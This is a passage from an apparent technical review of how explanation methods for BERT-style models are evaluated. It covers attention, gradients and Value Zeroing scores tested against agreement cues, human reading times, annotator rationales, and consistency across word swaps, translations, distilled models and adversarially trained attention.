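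For each layer, the study takes the scores in the [MASK] row and rescales them so that all are positive and add up to 1. It compares this list $S$ with a list $\xi$ that has a 1 for each cue and a 0 for every other token. The first measure is the dot product $S\cdot\xi$, the share of the total score that goes to cues. The second is average precision,

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,P_n,$$

where $P_n$ is the proportion of cues among the $n$ highest-ranked tokens and $R_n$ is the proportion of all cues found by that point. With a single cue, average precision is 1 divided by the cue's rank.

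Both measures compare the cue with every other token, whereas Ding and Koehn compare it only with attractors. Suppose the [MASK] row for "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne" gives [SEP] 0.35, [MASK] 0.20, "pictures" 0.10, "Martha" 0.04 and "Anne" 0.03, with less than 0.10 for each remaining token. The explanation passes Ding and Koehn's rule because "pictures" scores higher than both attractors. But its average precision is only 1/3, because two tokens score higher than "pictures", and its dot product of 0.10 is barely above 0.09, the expected value for random scores over eleven tokens.

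The cue should also rank high whichever verb the model prefers, so the expected ranking stays the same when the model is wrong. This helps attention, which can't give different rankings for "do" and "does". It doesn't help gradient times input, because making all scores positive removes the sign, which made a large difference in Ding and Koehn's results.

Raw attention did worse than random scores at highlighting the cues. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors helped considerably, but also accounting for the residual connection and the first normalization removed the gain. This is unsurprising because, by this measure, most of a vector comes from its own position, leaving little for the cue. Value Zeroing matched the cues best in all three models, before and after fine-tuning. The gradient methods highlighted the cues only in the early layers.

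Special tokens alone could produce a result below random, so such a result doesn't show that attention avoids the cue. Random scores for eleven tokens with one cue have an expected average precision of 0.27. If [CLS], [SEP], the full stop and [MASK] fill the top four places and the cue, "pictures", comes fifth, average precision is 0.20, even though "pictures" ranks above every other word. The study describes attention-based scores that concentrate on [CLS] in one example, so special tokens do seem to affect the ranking. Its result is good evidence against treating attention weights directly as importance scores, but raw attention could still pass a test that compares only cues and attractors.

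### Probing and blanking out

The second evaluation asks whether the cue gets more weight in layers where the vector at [MASK] contains more information about number. For each layer, a probe learns to predict "singular" or "plural" from that vector. The study measures its success by compression,

$$\text{compression}=\frac{N\log_2 K}{\mathrm{MDL}},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $K=2$ is the number of labels, and MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. Guessing gives a compression of 1, and a value of 2 means that the labels take half as many bits. In fine-tuned BERT, compression jumped at layer 4 (from 1.52 to 1.72) and layer 9 (from 2.03 to 2.45), where alignment with the cues was also higher.

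The third evaluation replaces the embedding of one token at a time and records how far the target's probability falls, counting only target and foil. It then correlates these drops with the word scores, after combining the layers of the attention-based methods by rollout. The table gives the rank correlations for both evaluations:

| Method | Probing, pre-trained | Probing, fine-tuned | Blanking out, pre-trained | Blanking out, fine-tuned |
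|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, residual and first normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

(For the probing columns, the study used GlobEnc and ALTI without rollout.)

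Gradient times input correlated with probing at −0.96 in pre-trained BERT and −0.99 after fine-tuning. The study concludes that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers, but a correct gradient should behave this way. In a given layer, it measures how much the vector at the position of "pictures" still affects the output. That vector matters less once the vector at [MASK] contains the information that the subject is plural. After the last layer it doesn't matter at all, because the output layer uses only the vector at [MASK]. The probe improves with depth for the same reason, so the two should move in opposite directions. This is a reason not to compare gradients with context mixing scores layer by layer, but it is little evidence against gradients taken at the word embeddings, which a tester would use to score words.

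Value Zeroing also came first when the study blanked out words, but a correlation of 0.26 looks poor. Squared, it means that the ranking by Value Zeroing accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ranking by effect, or 10% after fine-tuning. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because most tokens in an agreement sentence should have almost no effect, and their order is then mostly noise. Suppose that a score always put the most influential token first and ranked the others at random. In a sentence of $n$ tokens, its expected rank correlation would be

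$$\frac{3}{n+1},$$

which is 0.25 for eleven tokens. A correlation of 0.26 could therefore come from a method that finds the decisive word every time, or from one that is vaguely right about everything and often misses that word. Reporting how often the two lists agree on the top token would distinguish these cases.

The study does show one example of such agreement. In "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99, and Value Zeroing ranked "pictures" as the main influence. Gradient methods tended to highlight "hat". Because the scores have no sign, this may be a mistake, or it may correctly reflect that "hat" counts against "were".

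This evaluation may favour Value Zeroing because both work by removal. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made each of three methods come out best by changing how a removal test altered the text, and each method did best when the alterations resembled its own. Value Zeroing differs from blanking out because it leaves the attention pattern intact and measures a change in a vector instead of a probability, but both hide one token at a time and measure what changes. Before fine-tuning, Value Zeroing leads the norm-based scores, which remove nothing, by only 0.07, and the shared design could plausibly account for that. The cue alignment results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for Value Zeroing.

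### Reading times

Grammar gives an expected answer only for sentences built around a grammatical rule. For other text, researchers have used the time people spend looking at each word. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) correlated these times with attention in BERT, RoBERTa and T5, a transformer that maps one text to another. The times came from 12 native English speakers, who read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge their sentiment and 407 from Wikipedia to find relations between the people and things mentioned.

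Averaging the heads of BERT's last layer gave weak or no correlation with human reading times, while attention flow did much better. Participants read 48 of the Wikipedia sentences twice, once with the task and once without. For reading with the task, last-layer attention had a correlation of 0.12 and attention flow 0.62. The correlation between the two sets of human reading times was 0.72, so attention flow came fairly close to the best result one could expect.

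However, how rare each word is in English had a correlation of 0.49 with reading times on the same sentences. People look longer at rare words whatever they are reading for, so much of the match may reflect general properties of words. Fine-tuning BERT on either task also left the correlations nearly unchanged, although it changes what the model has to decide. On the film reviews, attention flow had a correlation with reading times of only 0.16 for nouns and 0.12 for proper nouns, the words that an agreement test depends on ranking.

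Brandl and colleagues also checked whether a ranking that resembles human reading identifies the words a model needs. They gave fine-tuned BERT models one word at a time, in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the probability of the right label rose. The best rankings came from two small networks trained from scratch on the tasks, whose scores matched human reading less well than attention flow did. Since these rankings didn't come from the BERT models being tested, the test may mainly measure how useful the words are for the task. Still, it shows that a ranking can match reading times less well and be more useful for the prediction.

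The choice of layer seems to matter more than the choice between attention and gradients. An earlier comparison on English text found that gradient saliency correlates strongly with reading times and that attention doesn't. Morger, Brandl and colleagues, in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, then found strong correlations for saliency, first-layer attention and attention flow in German, Dutch, English and Russian. The earlier English comparison computed saliency by masking every word in turn and adding up the lengths of the gradients. Those scores reflect how BERT restores a whole sentence, so they are only loosely related to the explanation of one verb.

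### Words that experts marked

A more direct approach is to ask people to mark the words that justify a label. The marked words are called a rationale. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa to recognise biased sentences from US news outlets. They had 2,762 sentences, half of them biased, and trained annotators had marked the words responsible for the bias. The rationales are short, averaging 1.7 tokens in a sentence of 31.

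Chen and colleagues measured plausibility by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. They also trained a second version of each model with an extra loss that pushed the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer towards the marked words. The last column of the table is for a separate test, described below.

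| Model | Training | Attention from [CLS] | Rollout | Attention times its gradient | Retention, 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | standard | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 | 0.57 |
| | supervised attention | 0.476 | 0.506 | 0.566 | 0.57 |
| BERT, larger | standard | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 | 0.92 |
| | supervised attention | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.535 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | standard | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 | 0.29 |
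| | supervised attention | 0.575 | 0.465 | 0.674 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa, larger | standard | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 | 0.07 |
| | supervised attention | 0.512 | 0.522 | 0.661 | 0.03 |

Attention from [CLS] and attention rollout both scored close to chance. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which makes the score depend on the model's output, did better in every row. The standard deviations are large, between 0.16 and 0.32, so small differences mean little.

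Training attention on the rationales made attention from [CLS] less plausible in both BERT models and more plausible in both RoBERTa models. The training loss may be partly responsible. It rescales the weights in each sentence to run from 0 to 1, then averages their squared differences from the targets, which are 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest. For example, a sentence might have 31 tokens, two of them marked. If one unmarked token, such as [SEP], has the value 1 and all others have 0, the loss is 3/31, or about 0.10, and the AUROC is about 0.48. If [SEP] stays at 1 while the marked tokens rise to 0.6 and nearly all the other words to 0.3, the AUROC rises to 0.97, but the loss also rises, to about 0.12. A model can therefore reduce this loss by taking attention away from all the words, without learning to rank them.

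The retention column reports a test of which attention heads carry the signal from the marked words. Chen and colleagues replaced these words with [MASK], then restored the activations that selected heads had produced for the intact sentence. Retention is the share of the original gap in predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences that this step recovered. Across the eight models, retention had no consistent relation to plausibility. The smaller RoBERTa, for example, had the highest AUROC in the table (0.687) but a retention of only 0.29.

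The retention figures also call for caution. The highest, 0.92 for the larger BERT, is a share of a gap of only 0.016. Chen and colleagues measured that gap with a separate probe on the [CLS] vector instead of the model's own classifier. The probe hardly distinguished biased from unbiased sentences, although the classifier did so well (an F1 score of 0.81), so the figure may reveal little about how the classifier decides. The lack of a relation between plausibility and retention may mean that they are different properties, but it could also come from noise in either measure.

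### From plausible scores to good ones

Plausibility tests are useful for choosing a method only if agreement with people is a sign that the method describes the model correctly. For that, people must agree on which words matter, and the model must use those words. If any one of several words would be enough to support the prediction, the test must accept any of them. The scores must also not come from training on the expected words.

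Annotators agree more on some tasks than on others. *Learning to Explain* measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if annotators agree completely and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Alpha was 0.84 for words that show the sentiment of a film review, 0.64 for words that make a sentence ungrammatical, and 0.46 for words that make a post hateful or offensive. A method that closely matches one annotator on the hateful or offensive posts will therefore differ from another.

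Even when people agree on which words matter, a model may rely on others. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, reaching 65.7% accuracy, and then removed the questions. BERT kept its original answer for 64% of the items, and for 68.4% of those it had answered correctly. A person would need the question, so annotators would certainly mark it, but for many of these items a faithful explanation of BERT might barely highlight the question.

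*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared models' confidence in the right label when given the full text and when given only the human-marked rationale. Over six datasets, BERT was generally more confident with the full text, which suggests that the unmarked words contributed to its predictions. ModernBERT, a newer masked model, was generally more confident with the rationale alone. Human rationales may therefore describe one masked model better than another, although a few marked words on their own are unusual input for both.

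A different problem arises when several words are each enough to predict the masked word. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, used short biographies in which [MASK] replaces the last pronoun. In one, the first sentence introduces Ron Masak as "an American actor", and the second begins with "He" and later has "[MASK] work". The name, "actor" and "He" all indicate that the missing word is "his", but BERT relied mostly on the first cue.

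Some plausibility measures penalize a faithful explanation for giving low scores to cues the model did not use, and others do not. Suppose a text of twelve tokens has two cues, BERT used only one of them, and a faithful explanation ranks that cue first and the other last. Average precision is then only 0.58, but the explanation would pass Ding and Koehn's rule, which depends only on the highest-scoring cue. In this respect the older rule is the better one to carry over to BERT, where cues can appear on both sides of the blank.

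### Attention trained to please annotators

Scores can also match human rationales because the model was trained to make them match. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) did this with a recurrent network that predicts how one person or thing in a sentence feels about or affects another. An extra loss pushed the network's attention towards the words annotators had marked. To test faithfulness, the paper identified the word whose masking lowered the model's confidence most, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, from highest attention to lowest, to find it.

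On a dataset with short rationales, training reduced this number from 8.5 to 2.0 when the prediction was right, and from 8.7 to 2.7 when it was wrong. A reader following the attention scores would also reach the marked words sooner, and accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7%. On a dataset with longer rationales, accuracy also rose, and crowd workers preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained in 18.0%, with the rest draws. But a reader following the trained attention would have to check 17 words to find the most influential one, more than in random order. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer rationales contained words the model didn't need. The trained attention would have passed a plausibility test on both datasets.

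Training attention this way is also harder in BERT. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) made the attention of recurrent classifiers more plausible, mostly without losing accuracy. They chose recurrent networks because preliminary experiments suggested they were unlikely to find a single BERT head or layer with plausible attention. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT's attention on rationales, which helped it with texts on new topics, but the results across all tasks and models were mixed.

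ExpNet, the method in *Learning to Explain*, leaves BERT unchanged and trains a separate network to convert its attention into word scores. For each token, the network receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the weight from [CLS] to the token in each of the 12 heads, and the weight from the token to [CLS] in each head. One hidden layer of 16 units turns them into a probability that a person would mark the token. The training rationales came from annotators for hateful posts, and mostly from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for film reviews and ungrammatical sentences. People annotated all the test sets. In each experiment, ExpNet learned from two tasks and explained the third. The table compares F1 scores for the words selected:

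| Method | Film reviews | Ungrammatical sentences | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet scored highest on all three tasks. Part of its advantage came from choosing how many words to select, while the other methods had to select a fixed number for each dataset. When scored on word ranking alone, ExpNet came first only on film reviews. On ungrammatical sentences, all 12 existing methods did worse than random selection.

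ExpNet doesn't change BERT's computation, so the higher scores can't mean that BERT has become more reasonable. They could mean that ExpNet is better at finding the words BERT uses, but ExpNet is trained to match the words people mark, and the paper doesn't test faithfulness. One of the paper's comparisons shows why such a test is needed. On hateful posts, a version that received only the weights from each token to [CLS] scored 0.503, higher than the full ExpNet. In the last layer, those weights affect only the token's own final vector, which the classifier doesn't use. ExpNet's most plausible explanations of hateful posts therefore came entirely from weights that couldn't have influenced the predictions, though they may be correlated with something that did.

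### The defence of agreement tests

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* replies to these objections by proposing to test methods on controlled tasks where the cue is the only source of the needed information. Amirzadeh and colleagues likewise say that agreement tasks provide a clear ground truth for plausibility. In "Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums", for example, only "museums" shows whether "this" or "these" is correct. A model that is right 96% of the time, over many singular and plural nouns, must be getting the grammatical number from those nouns. A method that regularly ranks them near the bottom is therefore missing something the model uses. This argument does not apply to hateful posts, where many words could reveal the label.

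This works well for sentences like the one about museums, but less well for "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]", where "many", "teenagers" and "were" are all plural. If only "teenagers" counts as the cue, a method that correctly highlights "were" as a word BERT relies on loses credit. A tester can count all three words as cues, or keep only sentences in which a single word indicates the grammatical number.

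Accuracy also shows only that a model relies on the cue across a set of sentences, not in each one. If BERT defaults to the singular, like the LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied, it may not need "museum" to predict "this". Reporting singular and plural targets separately would show whether a method fails mostly on singular targets, where it is less certain that the model used the expected word.

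## Faithfulness as consistency across similar inputs and models

Ding and Koehn's two consistency tests compare explanations that ought to match, either for two similar sentences or for a model and a smaller model that imitates it. The tester therefore does not have to decide which word the model should have used. Both tests can be run on BERT's attention weights with few changes, but it is harder to say what a high score would show.

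### What a word swap can show

If BERT predicts "do" for the same reason in "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne" and "The drawings of Susan [MASK] not disgust Anne", then "drawings" should score about as high as "pictures", and "Susan" about as high as "Martha". If the scores come from a head that always attends from [MASK] to the token before it, "Martha" and "Susan" each get nearly all the weight, and the two sentences' scores correlate almost perfectly. But the head would do the same with any other words in those positions, so its weights correctly describe one step of the computation without showing why BERT predicts "do".

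In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) found that attention in a network that detects fake voice recordings was stable but not always faithful. Part of this network attends to 13 layers of a speech model, and its attention pattern hardly changed when Won resampled the data (a rank correlation of 0.99). Won then removed the layers one at a time. For replayed recordings, removing a layer with more attention generally hurt detection more (a correlation of 0.62). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28. With only 13 layers, that figure may be noise, but it is not evidence of faithfulness.

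A low correlation is more informative if the swap did not change BERT's reasoning. The tester can at least check that $S_{\text{do}}-S_{\text{does}}$ is about the same in both sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption covers only similar inputs with similar outputs. Ding and Koehn, however, explained the same tag in both sentences, even if the model's prediction had changed.

### One dominant token

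Attention in BERT often concentrates on [SEP], and this can decide the result of the test. Suppose that the weights leaving [MASK] in two similar sentences are:

| | Cue | Attractor | Another word | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The cue and the attractor have swapped places, so the explanation of a correct prediction fails the plausibility rule in sentence 1 and passes it in sentence 2. Both rows have a mean of 0.25. Multiplying the deviations from the mean and adding them up gives

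$$r=\frac{0.03+0.03+0.04+0.3025}{0.04+0.0225+0.04+0.3025}=\frac{0.4025}{0.405}\approx 0.994.$$

[SEP] supplies three quarters of the numerator. Without it, the correlation of the remaining three weights is −0.5.

Rank correlation limits the influence of one very large weight, but it doesn't solve the problem alone. In this example, it is 0.5 with [SEP] and −0.5 without. Special tokens can still contribute a lot. Suppose that, among the eleven tokens of "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne.", [CLS], [SEP], [MASK] and the full stop always take the top four places in the same order, while the seven words fall in random order. The expected rank correlation is then 0.75. Dropping the three special tokens lowers it only to 0.33, because the full stop still comes first every time. Dropping the full stop as well brings it to zero.

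A tester should therefore remove special tokens and punctuation before computing a rank correlation over the words. But rank correlation gives the order of two negligible words as much weight as the order of "pictures" and "Martha", so it helps to report separately how often the cue and the attractor keep their order.

If the replacement for "nun" splits into two word pieces, every later token moves one position to the right and gets a different position embedding. Adding up the weights that go to a word's pieces restores the original number of weights, but the later tokens are still shifted. In template sentences, it is easier to use only replacements with the same number of pieces as the original word.

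### Pairs that should differ

None of these repairs changes the result for the head that always attends to the previous token. To detect such a head, the test needs pairs whose explanations should differ. Jacovi and Goldberg require similar explanations for similar decisions and dissimilar explanations for dissimilar decisions, but Ding and Koehn test only the first requirement.

One could swap the genders of the two nouns, changing "The nun bought the son a gift because [MASK] was kind" to "The monk bought the daughter a gift because [MASK] was kind". This moves the feminine noun from the second word to the fifth. If BERT predicts "she" both times, a signed explanation should change a great deal, but an unsigned one need not, because "son" may count against "she" as strongly as "nun" counts for it, so that both nouns matter in both sentences.

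Attention weights have no sign, so they need pairs in which a word stops mattering altogether. English has a few suitable words. In "These sheep [MASK] asleep", only "these" shows that the verb should be "are", because "sheep" has the same form in singular and plural. In "The girls [MASK] asleep", only "girls" shows it, because "the" goes with both. The two sentences have the same length and the same answer, yet the evidence has moved from the first word to the second. A faithful score should follow it, with or without a sign. (A single layer's weights might fail for a good reason, since the vector at "sheep" may already carry information from "these". Scores traced back to the input words don't have this excuse.)

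The result could then be a difference between two averages:

$$\Delta=\bar r_{\text{match}}-\bar r_{\text{differ}}.$$

A score that depends only on position has a correlation of 1 on both sets, so $\Delta$ is zero.

### Preferences for positions and words

Position preferences are a problem in explanations of masked models. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured them in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, using data in which no position or word should matter. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They then fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences, ten times each with different random seeds. The classifiers stayed near chance because there was nothing to learn.

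For each of 1,000 test sequences, they recorded which token an explanation method scored highest, leaving out [CLS] and [SEP]. Without bias, the top token should turn up equally often in all 20 positions. They measured the departure from this by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They did the same for the choice of word. The table gives averages over six methods:

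| Sequences | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Many punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT's explanations depended less on position and more on the word than BERT's did. The vanilla gradient had by far the strongest position preference on BERT (0.39 to 0.53). On ModernBERT, its preference reached 0.66 for full stops and commas, where it mostly picked the first token.

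The preferences were weaker in classifiers that had learned a task. Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognise whether a text describes a cause and its effect, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text consisted of three sentences of the same class, and the data contained all six orderings of each set of three. The most important word should therefore appear in each sentence position a third of the time. Explanations of BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts that described no cause.

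Kamp and colleagues reason that a position preference found in only some methods must come from those methods, since the model is the same. That doesn't quite follow, because the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things and can differ without either being wrong. A classifier trained on random labels may also actually react most to its first token. Still, a method with a strong position preference would do well on template sentences for the wrong reason.

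The six methods were four gradient methods, LIME and a variant of Shapley values, so the study does not measure how biased attention is. Its design would also work for attention. For predictions at [MASK], a tester could use sentences with the cue in many positions and check whether the highest-scoring position moves with the cue.

### Translations as similar inputs

Translation also changes word order, which makes it harder for a score based on position to pass. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used translation to build a consistency test for multilingual masked language models. They wanted natural inputs that resemble the model's training data, unlike sentences with deleted words.

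They fine-tuned multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-R, to decide whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Then they explained the models' decisions on English examples and on their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. An alignment tool matched the translated words to the English ones. Where several words corresponded to one English word, as "20 Uhr" does to "8pm", they added up those words' scores. Finally, they averaged the rank correlations between the English scores and the aligned ones.

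They tried two ways to reduce each word's scores to a single number. These are some of the results for explanations of the top prediction:

| Method | Mean of the dimensions | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Vanilla gradient, absolute values | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Activations of one layer | 0.56 | 0.70 |

For gradient times input, the mean and the dot product rank words identically because they differ only by a constant factor. Ding and Koehn used the dot product because it was much more plausible than the vector length. Here the same score is barely consistent across languages, while the vector length is the most consistent score of all. This may be partly because a length has no sign. It could reflect general properties of a word, such as how common it is, which a translation usually shares.

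The last row, layer activations, matters most for attention. These are the numbers inside the model at a given layer, and they don't depend on which output is being explained. They still came second in consistency, so a high consistency score for attention would not show that it explains the prediction. On a separate plausibility test with an English BERT, which used human highlights as the standard, the length of the activations scored only 0.44, compared with 0.65 for gradient times input.

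The test also partly measures the quality of the model. Average consistency was 0.36 to 0.41 for the four main languages, but 0.14 for Thai, 0.27 for Swahili and 0.25 for Urdu, where the models were less accurate. Across all seven languages, consistency and accuracy correlated at 0.83. If a model handles a Thai sentence poorly, its reasoning may differ from its reasoning about the English version, and a faithful explanation should differ too.

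Zaman and Belinkov point out that their test separates methods far better than removal tests do. The standard deviation across methods was 0.25, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for two removal measures. But a wide spread is useful only if the test measures the right thing, and layer activations give reason to doubt that it does.

Subject-verb agreement would be difficult to test by comparing explanations across translations. The English auxiliary "do" has no French counterpart, and French marks number in more places. "Les" is plural, whereas "the" can be singular or plural, so a French model has a cue that an English one lacks. Explanations of the same verb could therefore differ even if both are faithful. The method is better suited to explaining sentence labels than predictions of masked words.

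### Smaller copies of BERT

The model consistency test needs a second model that behaves like BERT. Several distilled versions of BERT are freely available, but developers trained some of them to copy its attention, so high consistency in those cases would be a product of the training.

DistilBERT is the most suitable. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, halved the number of layers and trained the student on three losses. One matches BERT's probabilities for the hidden words, another is the ordinary loss for filling blanks, and the third aligns the directions of the student's internal vectors with BERT's. No loss concerns attention weights. (Ding and Koehn followed this setup when they distilled their own models.)

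But Sanh and colleagues initialised the student with every second layer of BERT, including the matrices that produce queries and keys, so similar attention could be left over from the start. A student with random initial weights would avoid this, but its average score on a set of language tasks was 3.69 points lower. Running the consistency test on the student before any distillation takes less compute. If the correlation is already high then, it is weak evidence that the student learned the same behaviour.

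Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, chose to copy attention because earlier work had found grammatical information in it. Their student minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{attn}}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{MSE}\big(A^{S}_h,\,A^{T}_h\big),$$

where $A^S_h$ and $A^T_h$ are the query-key scores of head $h$ in student and teacher before the softmax, and MSE is the mean squared error. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLM*, copy only the last layer, after the softmax:

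$$\mathcal L_{\text{AT}}=\frac{1}{H\,n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha^{T}_{h,i}\,\Vert\,\alpha^{S}_{h,i}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $\alpha_{h,i}$ is the row of weights leaving position $i$, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two rows are equal. A second loss trains the student to copy the teacher's similarities between value vectors. Both methods match heads one to one, so the student and teacher must have the same number of heads, as *LEAF* (2025) notes. *MiniLMv2* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction by copying similarities among queries, keys and values more generally.

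| Student | What training copies | Copies attention | Matches BERT's word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | probabilities, directions of internal vectors | no, but inherits layers | yes |
| TinyBERT, general version | embeddings, internal vectors, attention scores | yes, layer by layer | no |
| MiniLM | attention weights, similarities of values | yes, last layer | no |
| MiniLMv2 | similarities among queries, keys and values | yes, indirectly | no |

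TinyBERT and MiniLM are therefore unsuitable for this test, because their general training teaches them to match their teacher's attention but not to predict the same word at [MASK]. (Jiao and colleagues do match predictions in a later stage, for specific classification tasks.) Gradients might also benefit somewhat from the copied attention, but far less directly, so comparing attention with gradients on TinyBERT would be unfair.

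### Comparing models of different depth

Each layer produces its own set of attention weights, so the tester must decide what to compare between BERT, which has 12 layers, and DistilBERT, which has six.

Distillation methods offer two ways to match layers between models. TinyBERT uses a map $g$ that assigns each student layer $m$ a teacher layer $g(m)$. With evenly spaced layers, a four-layer student of BERT would have $g(m)=3m$, so its layer 2 corresponds to BERT's layer 6. MiniLM pairs the last layers. Either is acceptable if the tester chooses it in advance. Trying every pair of layers and reporting the best correlation would overestimate consistency, as picking the best head does. The tester also needs to average over heads before comparing layers, because head 3 of one model has no particular relation to head 3 of another unless the student inherited it from the teacher.

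The alternative is to use rollout to combine all layers into one score per word, but then the model's depth affects the result. In rollout, each row is a weighted average of the rows from the layer below. Averaging can only make rows more alike, so in a deeper model the scores for [MASK] tend to resemble the scores for every other position. Two models of different depths could have identical attention in all corresponding layers and still differ after rollout. Reporting results for both paired layers and combined scores would be sensible.

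The tester should also compare explanations only on sentences where the two models prefer the same verb by a similar margin. Even then, explanations can legitimately differ, including those based on gradients. Gradients are certain to match only if the two models agree exactly on all inputs. If one model computes $f(x)$ and the other $f(x)+0.01\sin(1000x)$, their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by 10. A distilled model only approximates the original, so low consistency need not mean that the gradient is wrong about either model.

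### Same predictions, different attention

The model consistency test assumes that models that behave the same way also work the same way. For attention, the best-known evidence on this assumption comes from a dispute about recurrent classifiers. In these classifiers, an LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, and a single attention layer then averages the vectors.

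Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, looked for different attention weights that would leave a prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste", and the probability of a positive review was 0.01. Other weights that concentrated on "was" gave the same probability. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

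They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\alpha')=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\Vert\bar\alpha)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\alpha'\Vert\bar\alpha),\qquad \bar\alpha=\tfrac12(\alpha+\alpha'),$$

which is 0 for equal weights and at most 0.69. For each text, they searched for weights that made this as large as possible while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. On most datasets, many texts had alternatives close to the maximum. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words give the diagnosis away and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

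Jain and Wallace conclude that one can't say the model made its prediction because it attended to particular words. They acknowledge that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several good explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, base their reply on the first of these points. The network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with all the others. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they never showed that a trained model could produce such weights. A film review has about 179 words and the model outputs a single probability, so it is also unsurprising that many weightings give the same result.

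Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. With equal weights for all words, F1 on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they dropped such datasets from the discussion. They also retrained models with different random seeds to see how much attention varies without deliberate changes. It varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative attention weights found for those records less impressive. A test on BERT also needs the consistency between two copies that differ only in their random seed as a reference point.

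They then trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original's outputs with different attention. For each text, the loss was

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\Vert\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original, and TVD the difference between their predicted probabilities. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on different attention. These are the results for $\lambda=0.001$. The last two columns come from a further test, in which a simple network that sees each word without its context had to use the attention weights of one model or the other:

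| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Difference in output | JSD of attention | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
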